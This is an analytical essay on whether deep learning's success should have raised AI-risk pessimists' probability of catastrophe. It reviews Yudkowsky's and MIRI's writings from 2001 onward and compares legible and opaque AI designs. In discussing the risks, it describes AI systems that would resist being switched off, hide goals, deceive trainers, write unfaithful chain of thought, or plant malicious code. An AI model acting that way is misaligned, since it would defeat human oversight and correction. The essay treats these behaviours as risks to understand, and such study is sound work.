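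Opacity is a separate problem that makes all this worse. If engineers could read a network's goals from its weights, they would at least know when training had gone wrong. *AGI Ruin* says they have no idea what goes on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices", and that the contents are probably alien to human concepts. Yudkowsky thinks even a clear view would not be enough, because finding out that a system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build an equally powerful one that isn't. Some systems are also less opaque than others. He said in the interview that people understood the goals of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, much better than those of language models. AlphaZero contains a neural network too, but its designers wrote the rule for winning and the search that uses the network's outputs.

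### Why an engineered system gets a lower estimate

Let *a* be the probability that people solve the older layer in time, and let *b* be the probability that they solve inner alignment, given that they have solved the older layer. If failure in either layer means catastrophe, then:

P(catastrophe | engineered) = 1 − *a*

P(catastrophe | grown) = 1 − *ab*

Since *b* is a probability, *ab* can't be larger than *a*, so the estimate for a grown system is at least as high as the estimate for an engineered one, and strictly higher if *a* is above zero and *b* is below one. A pessimist who believed in both layers and gave the engineered route some chance had a prior estimate between the two figures. That estimate rose when deep learning won, and it would have fallen if an engineered paradigm had won instead. The two-layer argument therefore satisfies conservation of expected evidence, and the always-worse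 accusation doesn't apply to anyone who sincerely held that argument.

Critics can reasonably dispute the formula's assumption that *a* is the same on both routes. Collier's point about human writing is, in effect, that deep learning makes the older layer easier, since a network trained on what people have written about right and wrong may not need a formula for human values. But if *b* is 0.1, deep learning would have to make the older layer ten times more likely to be solved just to break even.

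Yudkowsky grants some benefit of this kind. Patel asked whether alignment was more likely with language models than with an AI that emerged from a ruthless simulated struggle for survival, with no human influence. Yudkowsky said it was, perhaps by a factor of ten, but that ten times a chance of nearly zero is still nearly zero. So he considered at least one other way of growing an AI worse than training language models.

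Patel also put the witch-trial objection to him, asking what kind of world would have made him more hopeful. Yudkowsky answered that it would have been "enormously better for alignment" if AI had consisted of much more powerful versions of the systems of 2001, because people then had some idea why a program gave the output it did. He thus made the comparison the critics ask for, naming an alternative that he says would have lowered his estimate. However, he made it in 2023, when deep learning was already dominant and he had good reason to remember the alternatives favorably.

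MIRI's research is somewhat better evidence, because the institute spent years on it. Around 2021, one of its members explained that the institute didn't think anyone could align deep learning systems in time, so it had bet on finding approaches to AI that would be easier to align. In the early years, MIRI may have pursued other approaches partly because it expected them to prevail. But an organization that thought all paradigms equally hopeless would have had little reason to look for one that was easier to align.

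### How much lower

The argument establishes the direction of the update but not its size. The gap between the two estimates is *a*(1 − *b*), which is at most *a*, so if people had little chance of solving the older layer, an engineered system would have been nearly as deadly as a grown one. In the table below, *b* is 0.1 and *a* varies. The last column is the odds of catastrophe for a grown system divided by the odds for an engineered one.

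| Chance of solving the older layer (*a*) | Estimate if engineered | Estimate if grown | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 45 points | 19 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 9 points | 11 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1.8 points | 10 |

Someone with the estimates in the bottom row can honestly say that deep learning cut humanity's chance of survival to a tenth of what it would have been, even though the two estimates are less than two percentage points apart.

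Yudkowsky's writing suggests that *a* was low. Many of the difficulties in *AGI Ruin* would face an engineered system as well.

| Difficulty | Does it depend on deep learning? |
|---|---|
| People must succeed on the first attempt with a system able to kill everyone | No |
| Good behavior must carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones | Partly |
| Training on a score doesn't make that score the system's goal | Yes |
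| Nobody can read goals from the weights | Yes |
| A capable planner has reasons to avoid being shut down | No |
| Human values are too complicated to specify at the first attempt | No |

Yudkowsky describes two strategies for the last two difficulties. Designers could build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and let it act freely, or they could build one that wants something else but accepts correction. He thinks neither would work on a first attempt, though he finds the second a little less hopeless. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would accept being switched off but wouldn't try to get itself switched off. The member who described MIRI's bet on other approaches also said that MIRI had expected the bet to fail.

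The pessimists' published numbers don't settle the matter. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that he had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. That is an overall figure, and if such a death requires superintelligence, the conditional estimate must be at least as high. If it is exactly 99.5 percent for a grown system, *ab* is 0.005. With *b* at 0.1, *a* is 0.05 and the estimate for an engineered system is 95 percent. With *b* at 0.01, *a* is 0.5 and the estimate is 50 percent. The published number fits both estimates, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have given a separate figure for engineered superintelligence.

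Two passages in *AGI Ruin* suggest a larger gap. Yudkowsky writes that almost all the difficulty lies in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that people who managed this could probably get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. On this view, a paradigm that made that possible would have lowered the estimate a great deal. He also says that none of the problems is impossible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, they lack the knowledge and the time to acquire it by trial and error.

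An engineered paradigm might have supplied some of that knowledge. People would have had to learn a good deal about how minds work before they could build one from parts they understood, and their abilities would have advanced no faster than their understanding. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement says that past progress in AI hasn't required much understanding of intelligence. Another part of the supplement, *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, says that insights that look simple in retrospect can take decades to find. A paradigm that depended on such insights would probably have arrived later and left more time for safety research. This is the best reason for a pessimist to think that *a* would have been higher on the engineered route. But people could understand how to make a machine intelligent without knowing what it should want, so it is hard to say how much higher.

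The pessimists can therefore consistently say that deep learning greatly worsened the odds of survival, but their own account of the older layer makes it harder for them to say that an engineered paradigm would have made survival likely.

### The remembered remark about chain of thought

In the reply under Collier's review, the commenter recalls that Yudkowsky once described the success of deep learning as a small positive update because of chain of thought and a large negative one because of inscrutability. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. The commenter thought the remark might have been a tweet but couldn't find it, so the wording is from memory.

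The substance of both updates is on record, however. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky called the loss of insight into AI systems grim news, but he described getting language models to think out loud as a small ray of hope and cited a MIRI project as proof that the institute had taken it seriously. For that project, MIRI (2021) offered $200,000 in prizes in November 2021 for the first pieces of a dataset that would train language models to produce visible thoughts, and up to $1 million more for anyone who could build it at scale. The project went slowly and never found enough staff. Harlan (2024) announced its closure in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* and said that the idea had seemed relatively promising, though still a long shot.

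The positive update was small because Yudkowsky doubts that the written reasoning shows everything. A network must be able to model planning to predict what a person will say about their plans, so it has that ability somewhere in its weights whether or not it writes anything down. *AGI Ruin* makes the related point that people's words only trace their real thoughts. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement says the fact that some AIs partly think in English helps less than one might hope, because the writing already shows signs of being unfaithful.

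Two such updates are coherent together. Suppose chain of thought multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.8 and opacity multiplies them by 5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4, and someone who started at a probability of 0.80 ends at 0.94, compared with 0.95 from opacity alone. A pessimist who counts chain of thought as good news must also accept that networks whose reasoning nobody could read at all would have been even worse news.

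### Where critics disagree

Some critics doubt that the engineered alternative was ever available. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) notes that every known general intelligence, animal or machine, consists of very many simple connected units, and that neural networks overtook hand-built systems for translation and image recognition within a few years. 1a3orn also argues that any model that learned to predict all human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to read, whatever its parts were, because it would contain an understanding of the whole world. If this is right, the two estimates are closer together than pessimists think, and the engineered route also deserved very little weight beforehand. With the estimates of 0.90 and 0.99 in the middle row of the first table above, a person who gave the engineered route a 60 percent chance would have raised their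 overall estimate by 5.4 points when deep learning won, while a person who gave it a 1 percent chance would have raised theirs by less than a tenth of a point.

Other critics say that trained systems have been easier to steer than the inner alignment argument predicts, so *b* is much higher than pessimists believe. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope expects existing alignment techniques to keep working, and thinks that human values form by principles not very different from those behind deep learning. Others cite constitutional AI, in which developers write principles in ordinary language and train a model further using its own judgments of its answers. They argue that this could hardly work if networks didn't understand concepts such as freedom. Pessimists reply that understanding a concept is not the same as caring about it. Kraus points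 out that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, test the results and make changes. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that alien motivations are a real concern but finds them less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because developers don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that would be safe to pursue without limit. Much of the disagreement is about whether success in steering today's systems will carry over to systems that can deceive their trainers without being caught.

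## What pessimists wrote about neural networks before deep learning succeeded

Yudkowsky said in 2023 that more powerful versions of the AI of 2001 would have been much better for alignment, but by then he knew that deep learning had succeeded. His older writings are better evidence because he could not have fitted them to that outcome. Nearly all of the early writings are his, since Soares joined the institute only in 2014.

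These texts give opinions on whether neural networks would ever lead to powerful AI (capability) and whether such an AI would be hard to control (safety). In the terms of the first worked example, a person's view of capability sets the probability they give beforehand to deep learning winning, and their view of safety sets the probability of catastrophe if it does. Someone who only thought neural networks would fail had not said whether the networks' success would make catastrophe more likely.

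### *Creating Friendly AI* (2001)

In June 2001 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length plan for building a "Friendly" AI, one that helps people and doesn't harm them. Yudkowsky (2001) expected the first powerful AI to be a program that could understand and rewrite its own code.

He listed in a table the assumptions that would make the task easier and those that would make it harder, and advised engineers to prepare for the harder ones. He wrote that people can definitely know an AI is Friendly if they can observe its thinking, but that an AI whose thinking is opaque could probably hide hostile thoughts from them. So he already preferred legibility for safety. Yet neural networks appear in the table only among the easier assumptions. He called them "self-opaque", apparently meaning that the AI can't read or rewrite its own network,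 so its training persists and programmers can go on correcting it. This advantage would last only until the AI learned to reprogram itself, but it shows that in 2001 he saw some safety benefit in neural networks.

He was scornful of neural networks' capabilities. He complained of overhyped projects that claimed "the same parallel neural architecture as the human brain" but turned out to have the neural architecture of an earthworm, or something worse.

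Yudkowsky's safety worries were mostly about evolutionary methods. Suppose someone copies an AI many times, mutates the copies at random and keeps those that play the best chess. He argued that this process preserves only the features that help win at chess, so any concern for people that the original AI had would disappear. With enough computing power, the process might produce a superintelligence, but probably not a Friendly one. He later made an argument of the same form about deep learning.

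He also thought Friendliness would be harder to achieve under some paradigms than others. He wrote that it would be "not too much harder, but still harder" with directed evolution, in which the programmers or the AI guide the mutations and can test for Friendliness as well as skill. Elsewhere in the same work, he said that evolving whole societies of AIs would make it "substantially more difficult".

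The most prescient passage is about computing power. Yudkowsky wrote that more of it makes AI easier to build but doesn't obviously make Friendliness easier. With a great surplus, evolving an AI would work at least as well as designing one, and Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped that work would finish first. He thought humanity might be all right with ten leading projects competing, but not with a hundred. Deep learning calculates its changes to the weights, whereas evolution relies on random mutation, but both replace understanding with a huge amount of computation. By this 2001 argument, deep learning's success was bad news, though mainly because it let careless projects win the race.

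### The chapter on global risk (2006–2008)

Yudkowsky (2008) was much more explicit in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft from two years earlier (Yudkowsky 2006), he again discussed capability first. Some early researchers had believed that training a network by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to change each weight, would make it intelligent. He compared this belief to alchemy because they could not explain why the training should produce intelligence.

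Yudkowsky made a separate argument about safety in the chapter, that Friendliness is not a module people can invent at the last moment and add to a finished design. He granted that neural networks and evolutionary programming had grown in power over decades of slow improvement. But he wrote that "neural networks are opaque" and that nobody can easily make them otherwise, because their inventors weren't thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. Evolutionary programming produces code that mostly does what people ask under the conditions they have tested, but it may also do something else. He compared the situation to the Y2K problem, the expensive repair of old software whose programmers had not planned for the year 2000. In his "nightmare scenario", people would have a catalog of powerful public techniques that combine to make unfriendly AI, and they would have to redo three decades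 of work before they could build a Friendly one.

The best early evidence for the pessimists comes from Yudkowsky. Years before deep learning took off, he objected specifically to neural networks because they were opaque, and he said it would be a nightmare if such techniques matured first. He also implied that a better alternative existed in techniques developed with safety in mind from the start.

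Neural networks are less central in other parts of the chapter. Yudkowsky described a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works, and wrongly believe that it will be friendly. A large enough collection of hand-written programs would fit that description. He feared powerful AI that its makers didn't understand, and neural networks were one way to build it.

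The chapter also contains an early form of the inner alignment argument. It retells a story in which researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on their test pictures but failed in use, because the tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and it had learned to recognize cloudy weather. Yudkowsky warned in a note that the story may be apocryphal, but said that failures of this kind are a real concern with neural networks. He applied the same argument to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for machines that learn to predict human happiness and take those predictions as their values. Yudkowsky argued that a machine trained on smiling faces might end up with pictures of smiling faces as its goal.

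Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to gain reward, is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of pursuing them. Hibbard was right that the framework doesn't require a neural network, but if a designer uses one to learn what counts as happiness, the tank problem affects the machine's motives. The exchange complicates the two-layer account, in which deep learning added inner alignment to Yudkowsky's older worries. Yudkowsky already had an example of the inner alignment problem by 2006, though he did not yet present it as the main obstacle.

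### The blog posts of 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote several blog posts about connectionism, the school of research that hoped to get intelligence from networks of simple connected units. In *Failure By Analogy* and *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he attacked the argument that neural networks would become intelligent because brains are intelligent and the networks resemble brains. He pointed out that two things can share some properties without sharing others, so people should work out what a neural network does by studying neural networks.

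The principle is sound, but it only removes one reason for hope and does not show that neural networks would fail. Yudkowsky dismissed them with more confidence than the principle justified, and his dismissal was badly wrong as a forecast of their capability.

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post from the same period, Yudkowsky recalled talking to a man who thought it wonderful that neural networks solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how your AI works is bad, and that someone who built an AI this way would have no grounds to expect it to behave well. This is the same point about safety as in the chapter, though here he made it in passing.

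Yudkowsky didn't favor symbolic AI either. In 2007 he made fun of programs that store "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two labels, with no understanding behind them. During their long online debate in 2008, it was his opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a post called *I Heart Cyc* about Cyc, the hand-coded knowledge project. This counts against a simple version of the critics' story, in which Yudkowsky backed hand-coded AI and turned against neural networks when his side lost. But it also means that his preferred alternative was a design nobody had yet made work.

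### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on a bank's algorithm

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, imagined a bank that uses machine learning to judge mortgage applications. The bank hides each applicant's race from the algorithm, yet the approval rate for Black applicants keeps falling. They wrote that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it instead uses decision trees, which sort cases through a series of tests, or Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, an auditor might discover that it is using applicants' old addresses in poor neighborhoods.

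Decision trees and Bayesian networks also learn from data, so the two authors were asking for learning systems that people could inspect, not for hand-written knowledge. The pessimists need this kind of legible machine as their alternative. However, the example is about fairness in lending and does not address how much transparency would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky later said the example was his. Bostrom needed something to say about the ethics of present-day machines, and Yudkowsky "really reached" for the example and did not much expect it to come true. He believed something similar had since happened.

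### The conversation of October 2013

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript, is the fullest record from before deep learning dominated. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met three critics of their strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on machine learning; and Dario Amodei, a scientist who now heads the AI company Anthropic. A neural network had won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, but few people yet expected the method to take over the whole field.

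Muehlhauser made the better forecast. He thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He added that people who had safety in mind from the beginning would build something very different. So at least one leader of the institute expected the less safe kind of system to come first.

Amodei described a case close to what later happened, in which Google builds a vision system as good as the human visual cortex within ten or twenty years, using statistical methods like those of neural networks. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put that system inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm, the learned numbers stayed separate from it, and the system only formed beliefs and didn't make decisions. He said he would worry about a black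 box full of evolving programs, or about a learning system that controlled the AI's own thoughts, but that hardly any algorithm of the day was like that. He said most machine learning was fine "at present level of power", but he would be much more worried if someone ran the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

In 2013, Yudkowsky cared about what job neural networks did, how powerful they were, and whether anyone had designed the whole system around safety. He did not object to neural networks as such. He said that designers who began with a Friendly architecture could use whatever method worked in many parts of it. He was "much gloomier" about starting with a conglomeration of methods and trying to lay a Friendly architecture on top, which he thought might rescue some individual parts but probably not the whole. Today's language models are closer to the second case, because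 companies train a large network for capability first and then train it further to behave well.

He also made most of the argument he would publish in *AGI Ruin* nine years later. Steinhardt asked why an AI's values should be more fragile than its beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong values. He imagined an AI that makes people happy 10,000 times in a row by getting them to smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything in smiley faces. When Amodei objected that the programmers had given it a strangely brittle goal, Yudkowsky replied that they never knew what its goal was, only how it had behaved so far. He was describing the inner alignment problem, though not by that name, before language models existed in anything like their present form.

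The participants then found the point on which they disagreed most. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, the reason would be that transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin". This is the dated statement that critics ask for, because Yudkowsky said, while the outcome was still open, what would make him more hopeful. He added that extra effort on transparency would help only if the AI problem itself turned out to make transparency easy.

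He did not expect that to happen. He argued that researchers had always looked for algorithms that work and only afterwards tried to interpret them, and that when interpretation was hard they gave up and used the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt disputed this history because he thought that people who build a system have to understand a good deal of it just to debug it. He also doubted that Yudkowsky's favorite example, the decision tree, was as readable as Yudkowsky supposed, since it may split cases along lines with no obvious meaning.

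In a brief exchange about neural networks, Yudkowsky recalled the old enthusiasm for networks that nobody understood. When Steinhardt remarked that neural networks were still around, Yudkowsky replied, "they lost, right?" Steinhardt said they were the hottest thing in the field. Yudkowsky answered that the newer deep belief networks, which researchers trained one layer at a time, were much less mysterious, and that people now liked theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Steinhardt agreed about that last trend. So both men thought the field was moving toward methods people could understand, shortly before it moved decisively in the opposite direction.

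The Open Philanthropy transcript also contains support for Collier's side. Yudkowsky said that an AI might start as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with something like an explicit goal. If every powerful AI ends up in the same form, how people built the first version matters less. He added that getting the AI's top-level values right would be about 10 percent of the work, and the other 90 percent would be building the rest so that those values survived self-improvement. People building an engineered system would have to do that work too.

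### AlphaGo and the later admission

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with a search through possible moves, had beaten the European champion at Go by five games to none. Yudkowsky responded on Facebook that a neural algorithm playing Go far better than the trend predicted was a warning sign he had named earlier in private conversation. He wrote that chess computers and self-driving cars had not been such signs. He took the result as evidence that the brain's methods are fairly simple and that current algorithms had begun to capture something basic about them, but he did not conclude that deep learning itself would lead to superintelligence.

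Nobody can check the private conversation, but the 2013 transcript shows that Yudkowsky already had the underlying idea. When Amodei described the hypothetical vision system, Yudkowsky first asked whether it worked the way the brain does. He thought it very plausible that most of the cortex runs roughly one algorithm, so a machine that processed vision the way humans do would probably be good at many other things.

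Yudkowsky offered the sign as an answer to people who asked him how they would know that little time was left. It doesn't imply that AI of this kind would be harder to align, so it bears mainly on the overall estimate. Each year of ordinary progress at Go should have lowered that estimate slightly.

In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he conceded that he had misjudged how far neural networks would go. He had not believed that adding more layers to transformers, the networks behind language models, would lead all the way to general AI, and GPT-4 had already passed the point where he expected the approach to stall. He said he should therefore be less sure what the next model could do. His old claim that neural networks are hard to interpret has held up much better than his claim that they wouldn't work.

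### What he said about the odds

None of the texts from before 2016 gives a probability of catastrophe. They contain only phrases, which the table sets beside his recent figure.

| Year | What Yudkowsky said about the odds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | He hoped to "win cleanly, safely", well inside the safety margins | None |
| 2006 | Superintelligence is "probably the single most dangerous risk we face", but fallible humans can succeed | None |
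| 2013 | Statistical testing can't give even a 90 percent chance that a superintelligence will work as intended | A limit for one method |
| 2025 | He expects AI to kill him | 99.5 percent |

The hope Yudkowsky expressed in 2001 was partly advice that engineers should plan for a wide margin, and it applied to a project that took Friendliness seriously. But he also predicted that such a project would need at most a tenth as much programming effort for Friendliness as for the rest of the AI, which suggests he didn't think failure was nearly certain at the time.

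In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that Friendly AI might be impossible for humans, but that it was "still more likely" that the problem is solvable and no one will solve it in time. He was comparing two ways to fail, so although the sentence is gloomy, it does not put the chance of failure above one half. At the end of the chapter, he wrote that if people came to understand intelligence completely, "maybe then we can win".

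These phrases would suit someone whose estimate was 50 percent in 2006, and perhaps someone at 90 percent. If the conditional estimate today is 99.5 percent, the odds of catastrophe are now 199 to 1, up by a factor of 199 from a 50 percent start or about 22 from a 90 percent start. Either would be a large update, which fits Barnett's recollection that Yudkowsky began to argue for a high probability only around the time deep learning emerged. Such an update is hard to reconcile with Collier's complaint that he never updates. But the starting points are guesses, and the rise also includes whatever he learned from years of unsuccessful research.

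### How much of the rise deep learning can explain

The record supports the pessimists on the direction of their update, because Yudkowsky treated opacity as a problem before deep learning succeeded. In 2001 he preferred AI that people can inspect. In the 2008 chapter he objected to neural networks by name because they are opaque, and in 2013 he singled out transparency as the thing that could prove him too pessimistic. However, the critics are right that he never said how much weight the objection should carry.

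Suppose he put the chance of catastrophe at 0.95 if AI was opaque, as neural networks are, and at 0.75 if it was legible. How much deep learning's success should change his overall estimate then depends on how likely he had thought opaque AI was.

| What he expected beforehand | Probability of the bad case | Estimate beforehand | Rise when deep learning won |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be opaque only if neural networks win, and they probably won't | 0.1 | 0.77 | 18 points |
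| AI will probably be opaque, whatever the method | 0.8 | 0.91 | 4 points |

His remark that neural networks had "lost" suggests that the first row applies to him. Someone who gave them little chance of succeeding could coherently become much more pessimistic when they did. His mistake about capability would then help explain why his estimate rose so much.

Other remarks from the same conversation suggest the second row. He predicted that people would build an AI, not know how it works, and eventually see it turn the world into paperclips. He also said that the history of the field gave little reason to hope for transparency. If he already expected an opaque machine, learning that it would be a neural network should have changed his view only slightly, unless he thought neural networks were worse than other opaque methods. His early writings don't show that he did. In 2001 he criticized evolution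 more harshly than neural networks, and in the 2008 chapter he criticized the two together.

Yudkowsky could answer that he had expected some opacity but not this much. In 2013 he had the impression that researchers cared more about transparency than they had twenty or thirty years earlier, although he called this opinion unstable. The networks that followed were far larger and harder to interpret than anything he had discussed that day, so they could have been worse than the opaque AI he had in mind. If they weren't, most of the rise in his conditional estimate must have come from something else, most likely MIRI's long, unsuccessful search for a solution.

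## Whether a legible paradigm with explicit goals would have been good news

Suppose AI had developed the way the builders of expert systems hoped. Programmers keep adding rules and representations until a symbolic program reaches human level, while neural networks remain a sideline. Unlike today's systems, this program works in a way people can read and has a goal that its designers wrote down. If deep learning's success was bad news, people in that world would have better prospects than people in this one. The pessimists' own writings give reasons both for and against that conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares have long wanted AI to be legible, but their most famous warnings are about written goals.

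### Four kinds of machine

A machine can have either property without the other, so there are four combinations to consider.

| | Written goal | No written goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | A planner that ranks outcomes by a formula | Many readable programs, each for one job |
| **Opaque** | A network trained from scratch on a hand-written reward | A network that learned its values from human text |

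The legible planner is the closest match to the symbolic program in the thought experiment. It has a model of the world, a set of possible actions and a formula that scores outcomes. Designers can read the formula, and the machine uses it directly to look for an action with a high expected score.

Expert systems in the 1980s were also legible, but they applied if-then rules and had no formula for ranking states of the world. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes a modern version. Language models would write ordinary code, and both people and other programs would review each change, producing a set of narrow systems that work together. A housekeeping robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog, with no central component that aims for a particular state of the world.

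Agents that learn games from scratch are opaque, but their reward is written by hand. That reward shapes the network without necessarily becoming its goal. For example, an agent that earns points for reaching a coin may just learn to run to the right if the coin was always on the right in training.

Today's language models are opaque too, but nobody writes a formula for their values. They learn human concepts by predicting human writing, and developers then train them to behave in ways described in ordinary language, sometimes in a published constitution. A constitution is explicit in the everyday sense, but it isn't an explicit goal in the sense used here, because the network doesn't choose actions by computing a score from it.

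### Why legibility might have helped

MIRI spent years on mathematics that suits the legible planner. Its research overview, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, favors approaches "that can be made transparent", such as precisely specified decision algorithms, over genetic algorithms. For safety, it prefers an equation that defines general intelligence to "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge". MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, sets out six areas of basic research that could make it easier to build reliably aligned superintelligence later.

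By 2018 the institute was looking for an alternative to deep learning. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described new research based on ideas that he, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein had developed. One theme was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start for transparency and ease of alignment. These foundations would replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Deep learning was already the leading approach when Soares wrote this, so he could have been reacting to its success.

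Legibility would have let designers check what a machine's parts were doing, as well as find mistakes in its goal. In a 2017 talk at Google, the basis of MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares warned that a system with a safe overall goal may contain subprocesses that pursue goals of their own, such as making the best use of memory. If people can't track those subprocesses, he said, it may not matter how safe the overall goal is. People have at least a chance of tracking them in a legible machine.

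Some people still wish that AI had taken this path. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* called the present approach terrible for safety, even compared with the alternatives. The commenter would divide an AI into a model of the world, a set of goals and a policy for choosing actions, and described a large language model as "one big uniform soup".

MIRI would not necessarily have welcomed every symbolic program that reached human level. The phrase "code kludge" applies to hand-written software too. A program with hundreds of millions of lines might be readable line by line but still be more than any team could understand. It would then count as opaque, even though people wrote all of it.

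The hoped-for alternative could also have included neural networks. Yudkowsky wrote many articles for Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which people build the first powerful AI from algorithms they understand and the AI does not extensively rewrite itself. Its example is a system running "correctly structured algorithms akin to deep learning" on a big company's computers while people continuously monitor what it is working on. Yudkowsky's 2013 answer to Amodei about the neural vision system fits this scenario.

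### The arguments about written goals

In the older warnings, a machine does exactly what its designers wrote and still causes a disaster. Soares's example in the Google talk was Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. If Mickey programs the broom to choose actions with a high expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0, the broom floods the workshop.

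It does so for two reasons. First, Mickey cares about many things that the formula leaves out. His full list might take off 10 points for a flood and a million if someone gets killed, add a fifth of a point if the result is funny, and continue for many more lines. Philosophers and alignment researchers call this the complexity of value. Second, the formula has no point at which the broom should stop. Even if the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, it can raise its expected score by pouring in another bucket in case there is a leak. A goal that sounds modest becomes open-ended when a machine tries to maximize the probability of achieving it.

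Adding an off switch to the formula is hard. The broom has a reason to stop Mickey from pressing the switch if it expects a lower score afterward, and a reason to press the switch itself if it expects a higher one. Soares described an attempt to correct the score for being switched off so that the broom expects the same score either way. The broom then has no reason to interfere with the switch, but it behaves as though nobody will ever press it. It would approve an update that deleted the switch as useless code, or build a helper that ignored it.

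Nick Bostrom made a similar case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His term "perverse instantiation" means satisfying the words of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* quotes a passage in which he imagines a programmer who writes a formal test of success and leaves an AI to search for something that passes. If covering the world in molecular smiley faces passes the test, and the AI thinks of that first, that is what the programmer gets. The AI might also wreck the world during the search, for instance by removing anything that could interfere with it.

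People now get code from language models by asking for it in ordinary language, and the models are good at inferring what they mean. The essay concludes that a user's badly written formula would not lead a language model to cause Bostrom's catastrophe.

MIRI did not expect anyone to write out human values in full. MIRI's research overview describes teaching an AI from data as more promising than coding everything by hand. Soares compared the task to recognizing cats. Decades of work on machine vision had shown that people can't specify by hand what a cat looks like, but can specify a system that learns it. He thought a system might learn the concept of value in the same way. The written goal in MIRI's preferred machine would then have been a short instruction pointing to something the machine had learned. Such a machine would have been less like a literal-minded genie, but its designers would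 still have had to be sure that the instruction pointed to the right concept.

### Which machines the arguments cover

The table below shows how far each argument applies to each kind of machine. The last two rows are the inner alignment and opacity arguments that pessimists make about deep learning.

| Reason for alarm | Legible, written goal | Legible, no written goal | Opaque, hand-written reward | Opaque, values from text |
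|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes a badly written goal literally | Yes | No | Yes, if it adopts the reward as its goal | Hardly |
| People can't write down all their values | Yes | Only if it has to judge what is good | Yes | Much less |
| It resists being switched off | Yes | Only if it makes open-ended plans | If it learns to plan | If it learns to plan |
| Training gives it an unintended goal | Mainly in subprocesses | Mainly in subprocesses | Yes | Yes |
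| Nobody can read its goal | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The same writers would clearly have had a reason for alarm if symbolic AI had won. MIRI would have been terrified if a legible planner had reached human level in 2017. Soares said in the Google talk that, however large a computer he was given, he could not make a smarter-than-human system put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. His point was that nobody knew what to write, which is a different problem from a neural network hiding its goals.

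However, pessimists could be terrified of a legible paradigm and still count it as good news, as long as the alternatives were worse. By their own arguments, an opaque machine with a hand-written reward was worse, because it adds opacity and the inner alignment problem to all the problems of specifying the reward. A pessimist who expected every powerful AI to have some written objective could therefore consistently hope that the AI would be legible.

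It is less clear whether a legible planner would be better news than a language model. The planner's designers would face the old problem of what goal to write down, which training on human text makes much easier for a language model. But language models are opaque and raise the problem of inner alignment, and the planner largely avoids both difficulties. The older arguments don't settle which problems are worse. Writers who were alarmed mainly by machines that take instructions too literally should prefer the language model, because it understands ordinary requests, while those alarmed mainly by hidden goals should prefer the planner.

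Legible machines without a written goal come out best in the table, but only on the assumption that they stay narrow. Segerie and Gédéon think a fully autonomous general AI would be too dangerous "even if transparent", and want their readable programs to remain limited tools. A reader of their proposal added that clever programmers can hide malicious behavior in code that looks fine or seems to contain only innocent mistakes. People would therefore have to be wary of readable code written by an untrusted AI.

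The distinction between the two opaque machines also affects the test of consistency. An imaginary pessimist might have started with these figures.

| Machine | Probability beforehand | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Legible, written goal | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Legible, no written goal | 0.10 | 0.75 |
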